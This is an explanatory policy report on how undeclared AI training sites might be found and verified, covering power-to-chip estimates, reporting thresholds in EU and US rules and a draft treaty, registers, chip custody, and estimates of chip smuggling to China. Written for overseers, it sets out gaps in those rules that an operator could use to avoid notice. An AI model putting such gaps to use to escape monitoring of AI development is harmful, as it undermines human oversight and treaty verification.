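# Secret and unmonitored AI development sites: how they can be found, entered and checked

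## What an unmonitored site is and what it can hold

An unmonitored AI site is a place where people develop or run advanced AI systems and which no outside body has the right or the means to check. It may be secret or publicly known. The term "undeclared site" is narrower and means a facility that its owner should have reported under a rule or an agreement but did not. A declared site is one whose owner has told the overseer where it is and what it is for. The overseer may be a national regulator or, if states ever agree to limit AI development, a treaty inspector.

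Sites matter because AI development needs a lot of physical equipment. To train a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability), a developer runs thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months, and the chips need a building, electricity, cooling and staff. Training produces a file containing a very long list of numbers, the model's weights, which anyone who holds the file can copy. A small site can easily hold a finished model, but it is very hard to fit the equipment for training one there.

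### Existence, contents and activity

Whether a site exists, what equipment it contains and what that equipment is doing are separate questions, and answering one seldom answers another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar separation in its framework for verification, which means using evidence rather than trust to check that a party keeps to a rule. Under this framework, a verifier can rule out undeclared computing only by accounting for all use of the data centres it knows about and also establishing that nobody has hidden others. A verifier that found every data centre could still miss a forbidden training run inside one of them.

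Outsiders know a lot about Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but not what work is done inside. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns the chips. *Colossus 1*, an entry in a public directory kept by the research group Epoch AI, follows the construction from a new road beside a former Electrolux building in April 2024 to the completion of a third electrical substation, and estimates the number of chips by type. In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to take the site's full capacity, as Quartz (2026) reported. By mid-June satellite images showed no major change since February, apart from some solar panels. Epoch AI knows of the new user because the companies announced it, and it assumes a start date for Anthropic's work there based on that announcement. An outsider can't tell from images of the site whether the chips are training a new model or answering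 customers' questions. They may well be doing both, since a large facility can run many workloads in parallel or divide its chips among several users, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* points out.

Most AI chips have a publicly known owner but no publicly known location. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce AI agreements, starts from a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but the facilities it had identified housed only 15 per cent of the total. That share is low partly because Epoch AI looked for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so the figure does not measure how much computing anyone is hiding.

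### The kinds of place

A company's own campus is the simplest case. For instance, Meta owns the Prometheus data centre, which Epoch AI estimates at 676 megawatts (MW). With such a site, the overseer has only one party to question, but no one else knows the answers.

When a site is leased, information about it is split between landlord and tenant. At Colossus 1, one company leased a whole site from another, but colocation is more common, in which several firms rent racks in the same hall and share its power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026) write in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that colocation accounts for more than 90 per cent of public data centres worldwide and roughly a fifth of global computing capacity, and that landlords rarely advertise who their tenants are. An overseer might therefore have a hall's address, floor plan and electricity bill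 without knowing which developer is training a model there.

A site abroad adds a problem of jurisdiction because the developer, the landlord and the land can each fall under a different government. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are putting billions of dollars into facilities across Southeast Asia, and American firms are looking for space in the same markets. Shah and Feldman note that US regulators have no jurisdiction there. Sites abroad can still be publicly known, and Epoch AI's directory names two in Malaysia.

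Underground and underwater facilities attract more speculation. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) asked whether a state could train a frontier model on the seabed. They found that power and cooling were manageable but maintenance was a severe obstacle, because large clusters break down constantly and people have to reseat or replace parts by hand. Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, about one every three hours. The study concludes that underwater sites are a less likely route for evasion than underground facilities or land sites that pass for ordinary industry. This conclusion concerns feasibility and is not evidence that anyone has built an underground AI facility.

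The last type of site is the home or private estate, which the law generally protects more strongly than business premises. Its importance for AI oversight depends mostly on how much computing power it could hold.

### What oversight attaches to

Existing and proposed rules on advanced AI mostly apply to developers, models or chips. A rule on developers binds a company wherever its staff work. A rule on models often uses a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which the developer must report a training run or get permission for it, regardless of where the run takes place. Export controls on chips depend on the buyer and the destination country. Baker and colleagues note that the United States controls exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. An overseer could enforce all of these rules without having a list of buildings or the right to enter one.

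The US government came close to regulating premises. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify who uses their servers to train AI models, much as banks verify their customers. A separate rule of January 2025 restricted where companies could store model weights and required safeguards at the data centres that held them, including keeping the weights on separate servers from other companies' data. Shah and Feldman describe both efforts as effectively dead.

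Officials do act against sites for other reasons. Shah and Feldman cite a Chinese-owned data site in Wyoming, which the US government closed in 2024 because it was near a nuclear missile base and might have been used for surveillance. Epoch AI's sources on Colossus 1 include a disclosure by the electricity provider and a permit for gas turbines. Such documents are valuable because they can establish that a site exists and uses a great deal of power. But an operator can comply fully with a turbine permit without telling anyone what its computers do.

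### From megawatts to chips

Power gives the most useful single measure of what a place can hold. The relevant quantity is IT power, the electricity that a data centre's computers can draw, leaving out cooling and other overheads. In round figures, Colossus 1 has 200,000 chips on 300 MW:

300,000 kilowatts ÷ 200,000 chips = 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per chip

Epoch AI's dated estimates are slightly lower, at 1.4 kW per chip in February 2025 (278 MW for 200,000 chips) and just under 1.5 kW now (340 MW for about 230,000). These estimates are not entirely independent checks, because when Epoch AI knows the number of chips at a site, it often calculates the site's power from that number and the power draw of each server. The two companies gave Quartz figures of more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips, which also imply about 1.4 kW per chip.

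An H100, the Nvidia chip the field uses as a reference, draws only about half of this power itself. Teague and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 MW, and that other server components and network switches bring the total to around 150 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives about 130 MW for the same number of chips. So 1.5 kW per H100 is a reasonable working figure, give or take a few tenths of a kilowatt.

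The power needed for a given amount of computing depends on the chip. Analysts compare chips using the H100-equivalent, a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own Ascend chips, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power, or 2.1 kW each. Colossus 1, which now includes newer Nvidia chips, needs about 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent. An overseer who knows a site's power but not its make of chip can therefore misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of nearly two. The power estimates are also uncertain, and Epoch AI expects them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

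### What fits in a house

An ordinary house has a supply of a few tens of kilowatts. A 100-ampere connection at 230 volts, common in Britain, can deliver 23 kW, and a 200-ampere connection at 240 volts, common in the United States, can deliver 48 kW. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent to the IT power of the large sites that Epoch AI tracks. If a house's overhead were in the middle of that range, each chip would need just over 2 kW in total. The British house could then run 11 chips and the American one 23, if they used no power for anything else.

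The table compares these numbers with those for larger facilities. The three middle sizes come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who round to about 1 kW per H100-equivalent.

| Place | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| House with a 48 kW supply | 48 kW, including cooling | about 23 |
| 12-metre container | about 100 kW | 100 |
| Small data centre | about 1 MW | 1,000 |
| Data centre of roughly 2,000 square metres | about 10 MW | 10,000 |
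| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW of IT power | 81,000 |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | 340 MW of IT power | 276,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW of IT power | 818,000 |

Frontier training is impossible at the scale shown at the top of this table. The 54 days of Llama 3 training used about 885,000 chip-days, which would take 23 H100s 105 years. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August of that year, according to Epoch AI. When it launched its directory, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if the trend held.

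However, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls over time. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that it falls by a factor of about three each year. Three years at that rate would cut the 105 years to about four. A small site can never catch up with the leaders this way, but a rule that forbids a fixed level of capability, rather than the leading edge, would have to cover smaller and smaller sites as time passes.

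Small sites can also contribute to research. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining (the first and usually the largest stage of training a language model) used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated that about half could have been developed with eight or fewer H100 chips, which a house's electricity supply could easily power. The transformer, the design underlying today's language models, was developed through experiments on a single machine with eight older, weaker chips.

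Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, so his results do not show that half of AI research could move into a basement. The count leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work of confirming that an idea holds up at scale, and it could not include innovations that companies have kept secret. Some techniques also need very little computation in total but many chips at once. The experiments behind ZeRO, a method for spreading training across machines, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s. The hardware behind a typical innovation has also roughly doubled each year. If this continues, the median will reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028, which would draw a megawatt or more, far beyond what any domestic connection can supply.

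A house or small bunker could store a frontier model's weights and, if the model is not too large, run a modest number of copies. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on one portable drive. At one byte per weight, the model fits in the combined memory of a single server with eight H100s, which would draw about 12 kW, a feasible load for a house.

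An unmonitored site can also hold people with laptops. A researcher at home can direct a training run in a data centre on another continent, and the house will contain no AI chips and use no unusual amount of power. For an overseer, this is arguably the most important use of a private place. It is also the use that a search of the premises is least likely to reveal much about, because the computation and most of its records are elsewhere.

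A household can be large enough to matter under some proposals. Of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the one with the lowest threshold would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s and their cooling need about 32 kW, which the American house could supply. An estate with a commercial connection or its own generators could power more, depending on its particular supply.

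### Technology leaders' bunkers

Public suspicion about private AI sites draws on reports that technology leaders are building bunkers. The best documented is on Mark Zuckerberg's estate on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. In December 2023 WIRED reported, from plans and interviews with workers, that the Meta chief executive was building a compound there with an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet (465 square metres). According to *Mark Zuckerberg's reported $100 million compound in Hawaii* (Morris, 2024), the plans showed two mansions with offices and conference rooms, joined by a tunnel that branches off to the shelter. The shelter had a living space, a mechanical room and an escape hatch. *Mark Zuckerberg insists the 5,000-square-foot underground structure ...* (Smith, 2024) also describes what appeared to be a blast-resistant door and separate supplies of energy and food. Almost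 everyone on the project had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and workers from different crews were forbidden to speak with one another.

When asked whether the structure was a doomsday bunker, Zuckerberg played it down, calling it "a little shelter" and "like a basement". The estate has since grown to more than 2,300 acres (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg is joining Jeff Bezos in Miami's billionaire bunker*).

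None of these accounts mentions computing equipment. At the density of the 10,000-chip building in the table, 465 square metres could hold about 2,300 chips. But these would need about 3.5 MW before cooling, more than seventy times the electricity supply of a large American house, and equipment to remove the heat. The reports mention an energy source but not its capacity, and everything else in them describes a place for people to live.

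The other much-quoted case is a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist. In 2023 he told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that reasons at least as well as a person). The journalist Karen Hao recounts the remark in her book *Empire of AI*, and *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) reports it from published excerpts. Sutskever expected governments everywhere to covet the technology and thought his scientists would need protection. Entering the bunker was to be optional. The account gives no location or design and does not indicate that anyone began building it.

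No public evidence links either the Kauai shelter or Sutskever's proposed bunker to AI development. Rumours about underground rooms at other billionaires' homes are even less well supported. The documented cases do show that rich people can build large private structures under strict confidentiality, and that an outsider may have to rely on leaked plans and anonymous workers to learn what is inside.

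### Lawful reasons for secrecy

Companies and individuals have ordinary reasons to keep a site quiet, chiefly to protect model weights. A thief who copies the weights gets the result of the training run without paying for it. Shah and Feldman argue that a spy in a shared hall could do this without an elaborate hack, by planting a device near a rack or swapping in an altered component. On this view, it is sensible for a developer not to say which building holds its weights. The same reasoning applies to trade secrets in training data and code. Baker and colleagues make confidentiality a condition of the verification methods they study, and they warn that careless verification could itself expose sensitive information.

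The physical security of staff and executives' families is another reason for secrecy, and some of this secrecy is routine. For example, county records for the Florida mansion that Zuckerberg is reportedly buying name a land trust as the owner, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, so a search under his name would miss it.

Developers also have a commercial motive to say little about a project until they have land and permits, because of local opposition and because several US states are pursuing policies to stop or limit data-centre construction. Residents may fairly object to this motive, but it has nothing to do with evading AI rules.

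Honest and dishonest operators would both use nondisclosure agreements, guarded gates and holding companies, so secrecy alone is weak grounds for suspecting a site. A multi-megawatt power supply to a building with no stated purpose, or a large shipment of AI chips with no known destination, would give an overseer better reason to look more closely.

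## Deciding which sites must be declared

A site counts as undeclared only if a rule required its owner to declare it, so the overseer must decide who has to report, and what triggers that duty, before any search begins. A high threshold leaves large sites lawfully unmonitored, because operators below it have no duty to report. If the threshold is low, someone has to read thousands of reports from universities and small firms.

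### Power, chips or computing capacity

Electrical power is the easiest criterion to check, because the electricity company already meters it and nobody has to know what the computers are doing. But a power rule also covers data centres that do no AI work, and it doesn't set a fixed limit on computing. 25 MW of IT power could run about 12,000 H100-equivalents with the hardware at Horinger, or about 21,000 with the hardware at Colossus 1. A fixed power threshold also allows more computing over time, because newer chips do more computing per kilowatt.

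An inspector inside a building can count its chips, and sales records can support the count. But the count gives a new chip the same weight as a five-year-old one, even though the new one may do several times as much work.

Computing capacity, in operations per second, is the measure closest to what AI rules are about, since most limits on training also count operations. No meter shows it, so the overseer has to calculate it from the makes and numbers of chips, which at first means taking the owner's word. The definition also has to specify which number format to count. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill from Mitt Romney and four colleagues, would have covered any set of co-located machines with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, but it did not specify a format. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per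 second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so the threshold could have meant 100,000 H100s (150 MW of IT power) or 50,000 (75 MW).

A rule could instead depend on what the building is used for, but this is probably the hardest test to apply. The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S.5054), which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would withdraw a tax break from any data centre "at least 20 percent of which is used for" AI. The bill does not specify whether this means 20 per cent of the floor space, the electricity or the computing time, and an owner who wants the tax break has a reason to choose the most favourable reading. The bill's reporting duty has no AI test and depends on power alone.

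### Thresholds in force and proposed

The European Union already has a reporting duty. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), anyone who operates a data centre with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must file a report every year:

500 kW ÷ 1.5 kW per chip ≈ 330 chips

Under the regulation, the operator reports the site's name, type, opening date, floor area and energy use, contact details for the owner and operator, and a code for the municipality where the site is located. Each physical location needs its own report, so a company cannot merge its sites into one national total. The regulation's purpose is energy efficiency, and an operator can comply without naming any customers.

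This threshold is low enough to catch any site that could train a frontier model, and many that could not. Compliance has been poor. About 770 facilities took part in the first round, roughly 36 per cent of the estimated 2,000 or more that qualified, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. Even that percentage is uncertain, because the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'* reports that no member state could give full information on how many data centres operated within its borders. Much of the shortfall may come from national systems that were not ready in time, so it is not evidence that two thirds of operators were hiding. But an overseer who relied on this register in its first year could not have distinguished a concealed site from one that was late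 to report.

S.5054 would start at 25 MW, fifty times higher. That is about 17,000 chips at 1.5 kW per chip, but the bill's term, "power demand", is not limited to IT power. If the 25 MW includes cooling and other overheads, which add 20 to 50 per cent to IT power, the threshold falls to between 11,000 and 14,000 chips. Other Senate texts use similar thresholds. The *GRID Act* (2026), which concerns the power sources of data centres, applies from 20 MW, and an amendment published by Senator Dick Durbin requires reports to the state from a peak demand of 25 MW.

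Operators under S.5054 would report monthly electricity and water use, peak demand, on-site generation, power contracts and backup supplies. This would take them fairly little work, since they already have the utility bills and permits. The bill does not require them to report the number of chips, the names of tenants or a street address, although the water source and power contracts would usually reveal the location. It exempts data centres owned and operated exclusively by or for the federal government, including the intelligence agencies. Officials could also write national-security exemptions for sites that serve both government and private customers. A domestic regulator might accept these gaps, but a foreign treaty inspector could hardly do so, because the inspector would be looking for secret state projects.

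At the other extreme, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, has proposed a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so in effect every larger cluster would have to be declared and then opened to continuing inspection. The coalition would locate existing chips through mandatory reporting, backed by supply-chain tracking, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

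Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. AI servers commonly hold eight chips each, so a university laboratory or a start-up would exceed the threshold when it installed its third server. This is the proposal's main drawback, and it mostly affects people with no ambition to build a frontier model. Enforcement would also be awkward, because sixteen H100s use too little electricity to stand out among ordinary businesses. The overseer would have to depend on records of who bought the chips.

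In September 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have required quarterly reports on clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second and networked at 300 gigabits per second or faster. The reports would have covered plans for the following six months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The proposal was based mainly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which told the department to collect the location and total computing power of each large cluster. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the department never made the rule final. Romney's bill, introduced in December 2024, lapsed two weeks later when that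 Congress ended.

The table shows how long a site just below each threshold would need to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that the draft treaty would allow in any training run, and 10²⁶, the level at which California's SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model. The times assume H100s running at half of their 16-bit peak.

| Rule | Threshold | Chips | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
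| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | more than 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 4 years | 400 years |
| EU regulation (European Commission) | 500 kW of IT power | 330 | 10 weeks | 19 years |
| S.5054 (U.S. Senate) | 25 MW | 17,000 | 33 hours | 4½ months |
| 2024 proposal (Bureau of Industry and Security) | 10²⁰ operations per second | 100,000 | under 6 hours | 23 days |

A site just under the S.5054 threshold could thus take less than five months to train a model large enough to fall under California's law. A site just under the 2024 proposal's threshold could do it in just over three weeks. An overseer who used either threshold for a register of AI sites would therefore miss sites that can train such models. Neither threshold was meant to cover every such site. S.5054 is about electricity and water, and the 2024 proposal would also have made developers report any model above 10²⁶ operations,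 wherever they trained it.

The European threshold is much better at catching frontier training, though a site below it could exceed the treaty's limit in about ten weeks. The draft treaty also has a small gap, because a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could still carry out a training run that needs approval. The treaty requires approval for runs above 10²² operations, which 16 H100s could complete in about two weeks. Scher and colleagues defend low limits by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and that models trained with a given amount of computation keep getting more capable.

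For a rule aimed at frontier training, a threshold near the European figure of 500 kW looks like the best compromise. It would produce a few thousand reports across the EU, which a regulator can process, and a site that size draws enough power for an electricity company to notice. The 16-chip limit makes sense only if the aim is to stop nearly all advanced AI development, including the small-scale research that Barnett catalogued. Any rule based only on the size of each site can miss work that a developer spreads over several sites.

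### Owner, operator or tenant

Who has to file the declaration matters a great deal for a leased hall, because the landlord and tenant each hold only part of the information, but it hardly matters for a company's own campus.

The European regulation places the reporting duty on the operator, which in a colocation hall is the landlord, not the customers who install the servers. In the first two reporting rounds, a colocation operator that could not gather full data on the equipment could estimate how much of its floor the report covered. The regulation also lets operators collect figures from their customers through "an anonymous internal reporting mechanism". This is reasonable for an energy survey, but an AI overseer would see an entry for, say, a 20 MW colocation hall in a certain municipality and could not tell whether one developer or forty banks used it.

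Romney's bill would have required a data centre's owner to declare it. The bill defined a data centre as a set of machines, which suggests that the owner of the chips would have filed, giving only a name and a location. At Colossus 1, SpaceXAI would have filed, and the entry would have stayed the same when Anthropic took over the whole capacity. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that the 2024 Commerce proposal covered anyone acquiring or possessing a large cluster. The GRID Act is the broadest, covering any private company that owns, operates or maintains a data centre, or plans to do so within five years.

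A duty on tenants is harder to apply to those who only get access to someone else's servers, because they may not know which building their work runs in. The European regulation calls them co-hosting customers, and they can still report what the work is. It distinguishes them from colocation customers, who own and manage their servers and can report how many chips they have and where.

The overseer would learn most by requiring separate reports from the landlord and from whoever controls the chips. If a landlord declares 40 MW of leased capacity in a hall and its tenants' declarations add up to 15 MW, the overseer can ask about the other 25 MW. Separate reports mean more paperwork, and the two parties could still agree on a false story, but both companies would then have to sign it, and each would be liable for its own report.

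### State laws on frontier developers

The strongest AI laws in the United States apply to developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and requires large developers to register. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028.

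None of these main duties requires a developer to list its data centres, so it can publish its framework, register and report every incident without saying where it trains its models or keeps their weights. Because the laws apply to the company, they bind a developer that trains in Texas or Malaysia as much as one that trains in Sacramento, which a rule that applied to premises could not easily do.

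The laws may still reveal some information about sites indirectly. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover the security of unreleased model weights, and an auditor in Illinois who wanted to test such a promise would have reason to ask which buildings hold them. But the auditor would learn only about the sites that the developer mentioned. A state official using all three laws could demand many documents from a known developer but would still have no register of sites to check a building against. The only thing the laws do about a developer unknown to the state is require it to come forward.

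### Secrecy before a site opens

Developers often ask local officials and electricity companies to sign non-disclosure agreements before discussing a project, so the people who know most about a planned site may be unable to talk about it. A project by Applied Digital, a Dallas company that builds data centres and leases them to large technology firms, shows how long this early secrecy can last, although none of the accounts of the project mentions such an agreement.

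In January 2026 Applied Digital announced that it had broken ground on Delta Forge 1, a site that would draw 430 MW from the grid and supply up to 300 MW to computers, enough for about 200,000 chips. Capacity's *Applied Digital breaks ground on AI Factory in US* (2026) could give the location only as "a Southern US state". Tom's Hardware's *New AI data center buildout being done in secret location* cites an interview with The Register, a technology news site, in which the chief executive, Wes Cummins, said the company was withholding the location because towns of a few hundred people have no staff to handle national media attention. "We're not trying to hide anything," he said, and the company intended to name the place by February. Tom's Hardware instead attributed the secrecy to fear of a local backlash, which earlier Applied Digital projects had met.

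Local records revealed the location well before the formal announcement. The company had bought 672 acres near Boyce, Louisiana, in December 2025 for $26.9 million. In February the local development district voted to create a special zone for the land, at a meeting where residents raised concerns about water and electricity costs. In March the Rapides Parish Journal's *Construction at Boyce data center site along I-49* (2026) reported that drivers could see a large white tent and graded earth from the motorway. It also reported that the parcel's assessed value had risen from $257,350 to more than $25 million after officials reclassified it from agricultural to industrial land. The company did not answer the newspaper's request for comment, and nobody had publicly named a tenant. By early June, Area Development's *Applied Digital Plans Rapides Parish, Louisiana, Operations* (2026) had also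 reported the location. The state's announcement, Louisiana Economic Development's *Central Louisiana Secures $3.6 Billion Applied Digital AI Factory Campus*, confirms that the Boyce site is Delta Forge 1 and gives mid-2027 as the expected start of operations.

Cummins's account fits these facts reasonably well, since the company disclosed the site's existence and size before its location. But the reporting rules above that depend on operation would not have revealed the site any sooner than the local newspaper did. S.5054 requires a first disclosure 180 days before a data centre opens, which for Delta Forge 1 means around the end of 2026, almost a year after work began. Reports under the European regulation cover only years in which a site has operated, so an equivalent European site would first report in May 2028. If a regulator wants to inspect the wiring or install monitoring equipment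 before training starts, the duty to report should begin when the developer buys the land or applies for power. The GRID Act's five-year planning horizon is closer to what such a regulator needs.

S.5054 would void any contract terms, including those in non-disclosure agreements, that prevent, delay or penalise a disclosure the bill requires. It would also protect electricity companies and local governments from lawsuits for complying. Officials could question the electricity or water company directly, and the company would not need the operator's permission to answer. This power may be the most useful, because it gives the overseer a second source for checking every operator's figures. But agreements about anything else would remain valid, and since the bill does not require disclosure of tenants or chips, a landlord could still require a whole town to keep both secret.

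Legislators in several states also considered limits on such agreements in 2026. Other state laws make the agreements matter more. For example, Florida's Senate Bill 484, listed as enacted in ION Analytics' *DWM Data Center Legislative Tracker* (2026), specifies that local governments keep their authority over planning for very large electricity users. Residents can hardly influence how a council uses that authority if its members have promised not to say who is applying.

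Penalties need to be in proportion to what the sites cost. An operator that knowingly failed to report under S.5054 would owe up to $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year. That is about 1 per cent of the $3.6 billion cost of the Boyce campus, and a company with a strong reason for secrecy might pay it rather than report. Romney's bill would have allowed penalties of $1 million a day.

### The register as a target list

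Many people in the industry would object that attackers could use a list of AI sites to choose targets. The danger is real, since strikes hit data centres in the Gulf in 2026. The list would also help the spies and thieves whom Shah and Feldman worry about.

The risk added by a public register depends on what it contains. Hiding the address of a very large campus achieves little, because anyone with satellite images can find it and Epoch AI's public directory already describes many of the biggest. Details of what is inside a site are more sensitive. S.5054 would have the government publish each site's backup capacity and how much fuel it stores. Residents have a fair interest in knowing about a large fuel store near their homes, but those figures would also help an attacker judge how long the site could run after losing its grid connection. Publication is riskier for smaller sites, because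 a hall that holds valuable weights may be protected mainly by how few people know the weights are there.

The usual reply is to keep the register confidential, as Europe already does. National governments can see every report from their own territory, and the European Commission can see all of them. Both must keep figures for individual data centres secret, and the Commission publishes only totals on its dashboard. Europe may become more open, however. The European Commission's *EU data centre labelling scheme draft annexes* (2026) would put a data centre's name, operator and location on a public energy label.

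If the register is confidential, outsiders can no longer correct it. A resident of Boyce who saw the white tent could have noticed that the site was missing from a public list, but not from a secret one. A complete secret register would also be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service, so the overseer would have to guard it about as well as the developers guard their weights. It would be sensible to publish the existence, operator and approximate size of each large site, and to keep exact layouts, chip counts, tenants and backup arrangements for the overseer alone.

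This works within one country but is much less reassuring under a treaty, where the rival state is both the inspector and the most likely attacker. The United States and China could keep a joint register from the public, but each would still give the other a list of its most valuable computing sites. Since both can already find the largest campuses by satellite, the list would mainly expose smaller sites, and a threshold as low as 16 chips would require each side to declare almost all of them.

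## Accounting for AI chips

A register of sites depends on owners declaring them. An overseer who doubts that all of them have done so can find out how many AI chips the factories have made and ask where each one is now. If the declared sites hold fewer chips than exist, the rest must be elsewhere.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends watching both chips and data centres but says chips will probably be the more reliable guide. Far fewer companies can make advanced AI chips than can put up a large building. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on the market, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the great majority at a handful of plants. An H100 chip cost roughly $30,000 in 2025, enough that buyers and sellers record each sale. Counting chips also comes closer than counting buildings to measuring what AI rules try to limit. Developers can increasingly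 train one model across several sites, so an overseer looking for a single enormous building might miss a training run that a full count of chips would cover.

Chips are harder to account for because they can be moved. A server with eight H100s fits on a pallet and may change hands several times after its first sale. An overseer therefore needs a chain of custody, a record of who has held each chip and where, from the factory to the server rack.

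### From factory to rack

Companies hold much of the information needed for a registry of every AI chip, but nobody has compiled it. The registry would track each chip by its serial number. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute complained that the most powerful AI hardware has a weaker chain of custody than a pair of trainers, according to 3DTested, which quotes him from the Financial Times.

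| Step | What the registry would record | Who or what could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | serial number, model and date of each working chip | supplies of silicon wafers and memory |
| Distributor | buyer, shipping date and destination | the buyer's receipt, customs papers |
| Server maker | which chips went into which server | orders for other server parts |
| Owner | the company that controls the server, and its parent company | the landlord's declaration |
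| Rack | building, hall and date of installation | electricity use, an inspector's count |

The last column matters as much as the middle one, because an entry that only one company can confirm is little better than a declaration. Later resales, moves to another site, repairs and the chip's eventual destruction also need entries.

The record has to begin at the factory rather than at the first sale, because Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centres, and a registry of sales would miss many of them. Some chips also fail their tests, and the overseer would need evidence that the factory scrapped those.

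The middle of the chain is the hardest part to follow. Nvidia supplies server makers such as Supermicro and Dell, which sell complete machines to cloud companies and distributors, some of which resell them. By the last sale, the machines may have passed through several countries, and perhaps only the last seller has met the customer. Comparing the registry with the register of sites would help here. A company that buys 10,000 H100s needs about 15 MW to run them. If it has declared no site with that much power, the overseer can ask why before the servers ship.

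### Smuggling to China

The best evidence of how many chips can drop out of the existing records comes from China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many got there anyway by the end of 2025. It uses indictments and investigative journalism to make two separate estimates, one by following chips as they leave the legal supply chain and the other by looking at the market for them inside China.

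The first estimate is based on a database of 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that capacity. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through a front company that allegedly had no room to store or use most of what it ordered. The other is a gap of about 50,000 chips between what the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed imported and what Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites.

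The figure of nearly 300,000 is therefore a sum of allegations, most of which no court has yet tested. The Supermicro indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, although other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. Epoch AI allows for this uncertainty and for the possibility that none of the missing Megaspeed chips went to China.

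The researchers then had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. They drew on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where detection rates are about 25 and 33 per cent respectively. Their median estimate for smuggling is 25 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note. The result depends heavily on this guess. Suppose 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, a figure that roughly reproduces the study's median. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 520,000. If they detect a tenth, it is 1.3 million, and if they detect 80 per cent, it is only about 160,000.

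The second estimate relies on vendors being able to look for customers fairly openly, since selling these chips is legal inside China. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 a month later. The researchers multiplied a plausible number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024, 20 to 200 in 2025) by a plausible volume for each, generally about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. They raised the upper limit for the months in 2025 when the US government also blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Finally, they scaled up the result, assuming that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such vendors.

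| Estimate, to the end of 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion from the supply chain | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale inside China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Both combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

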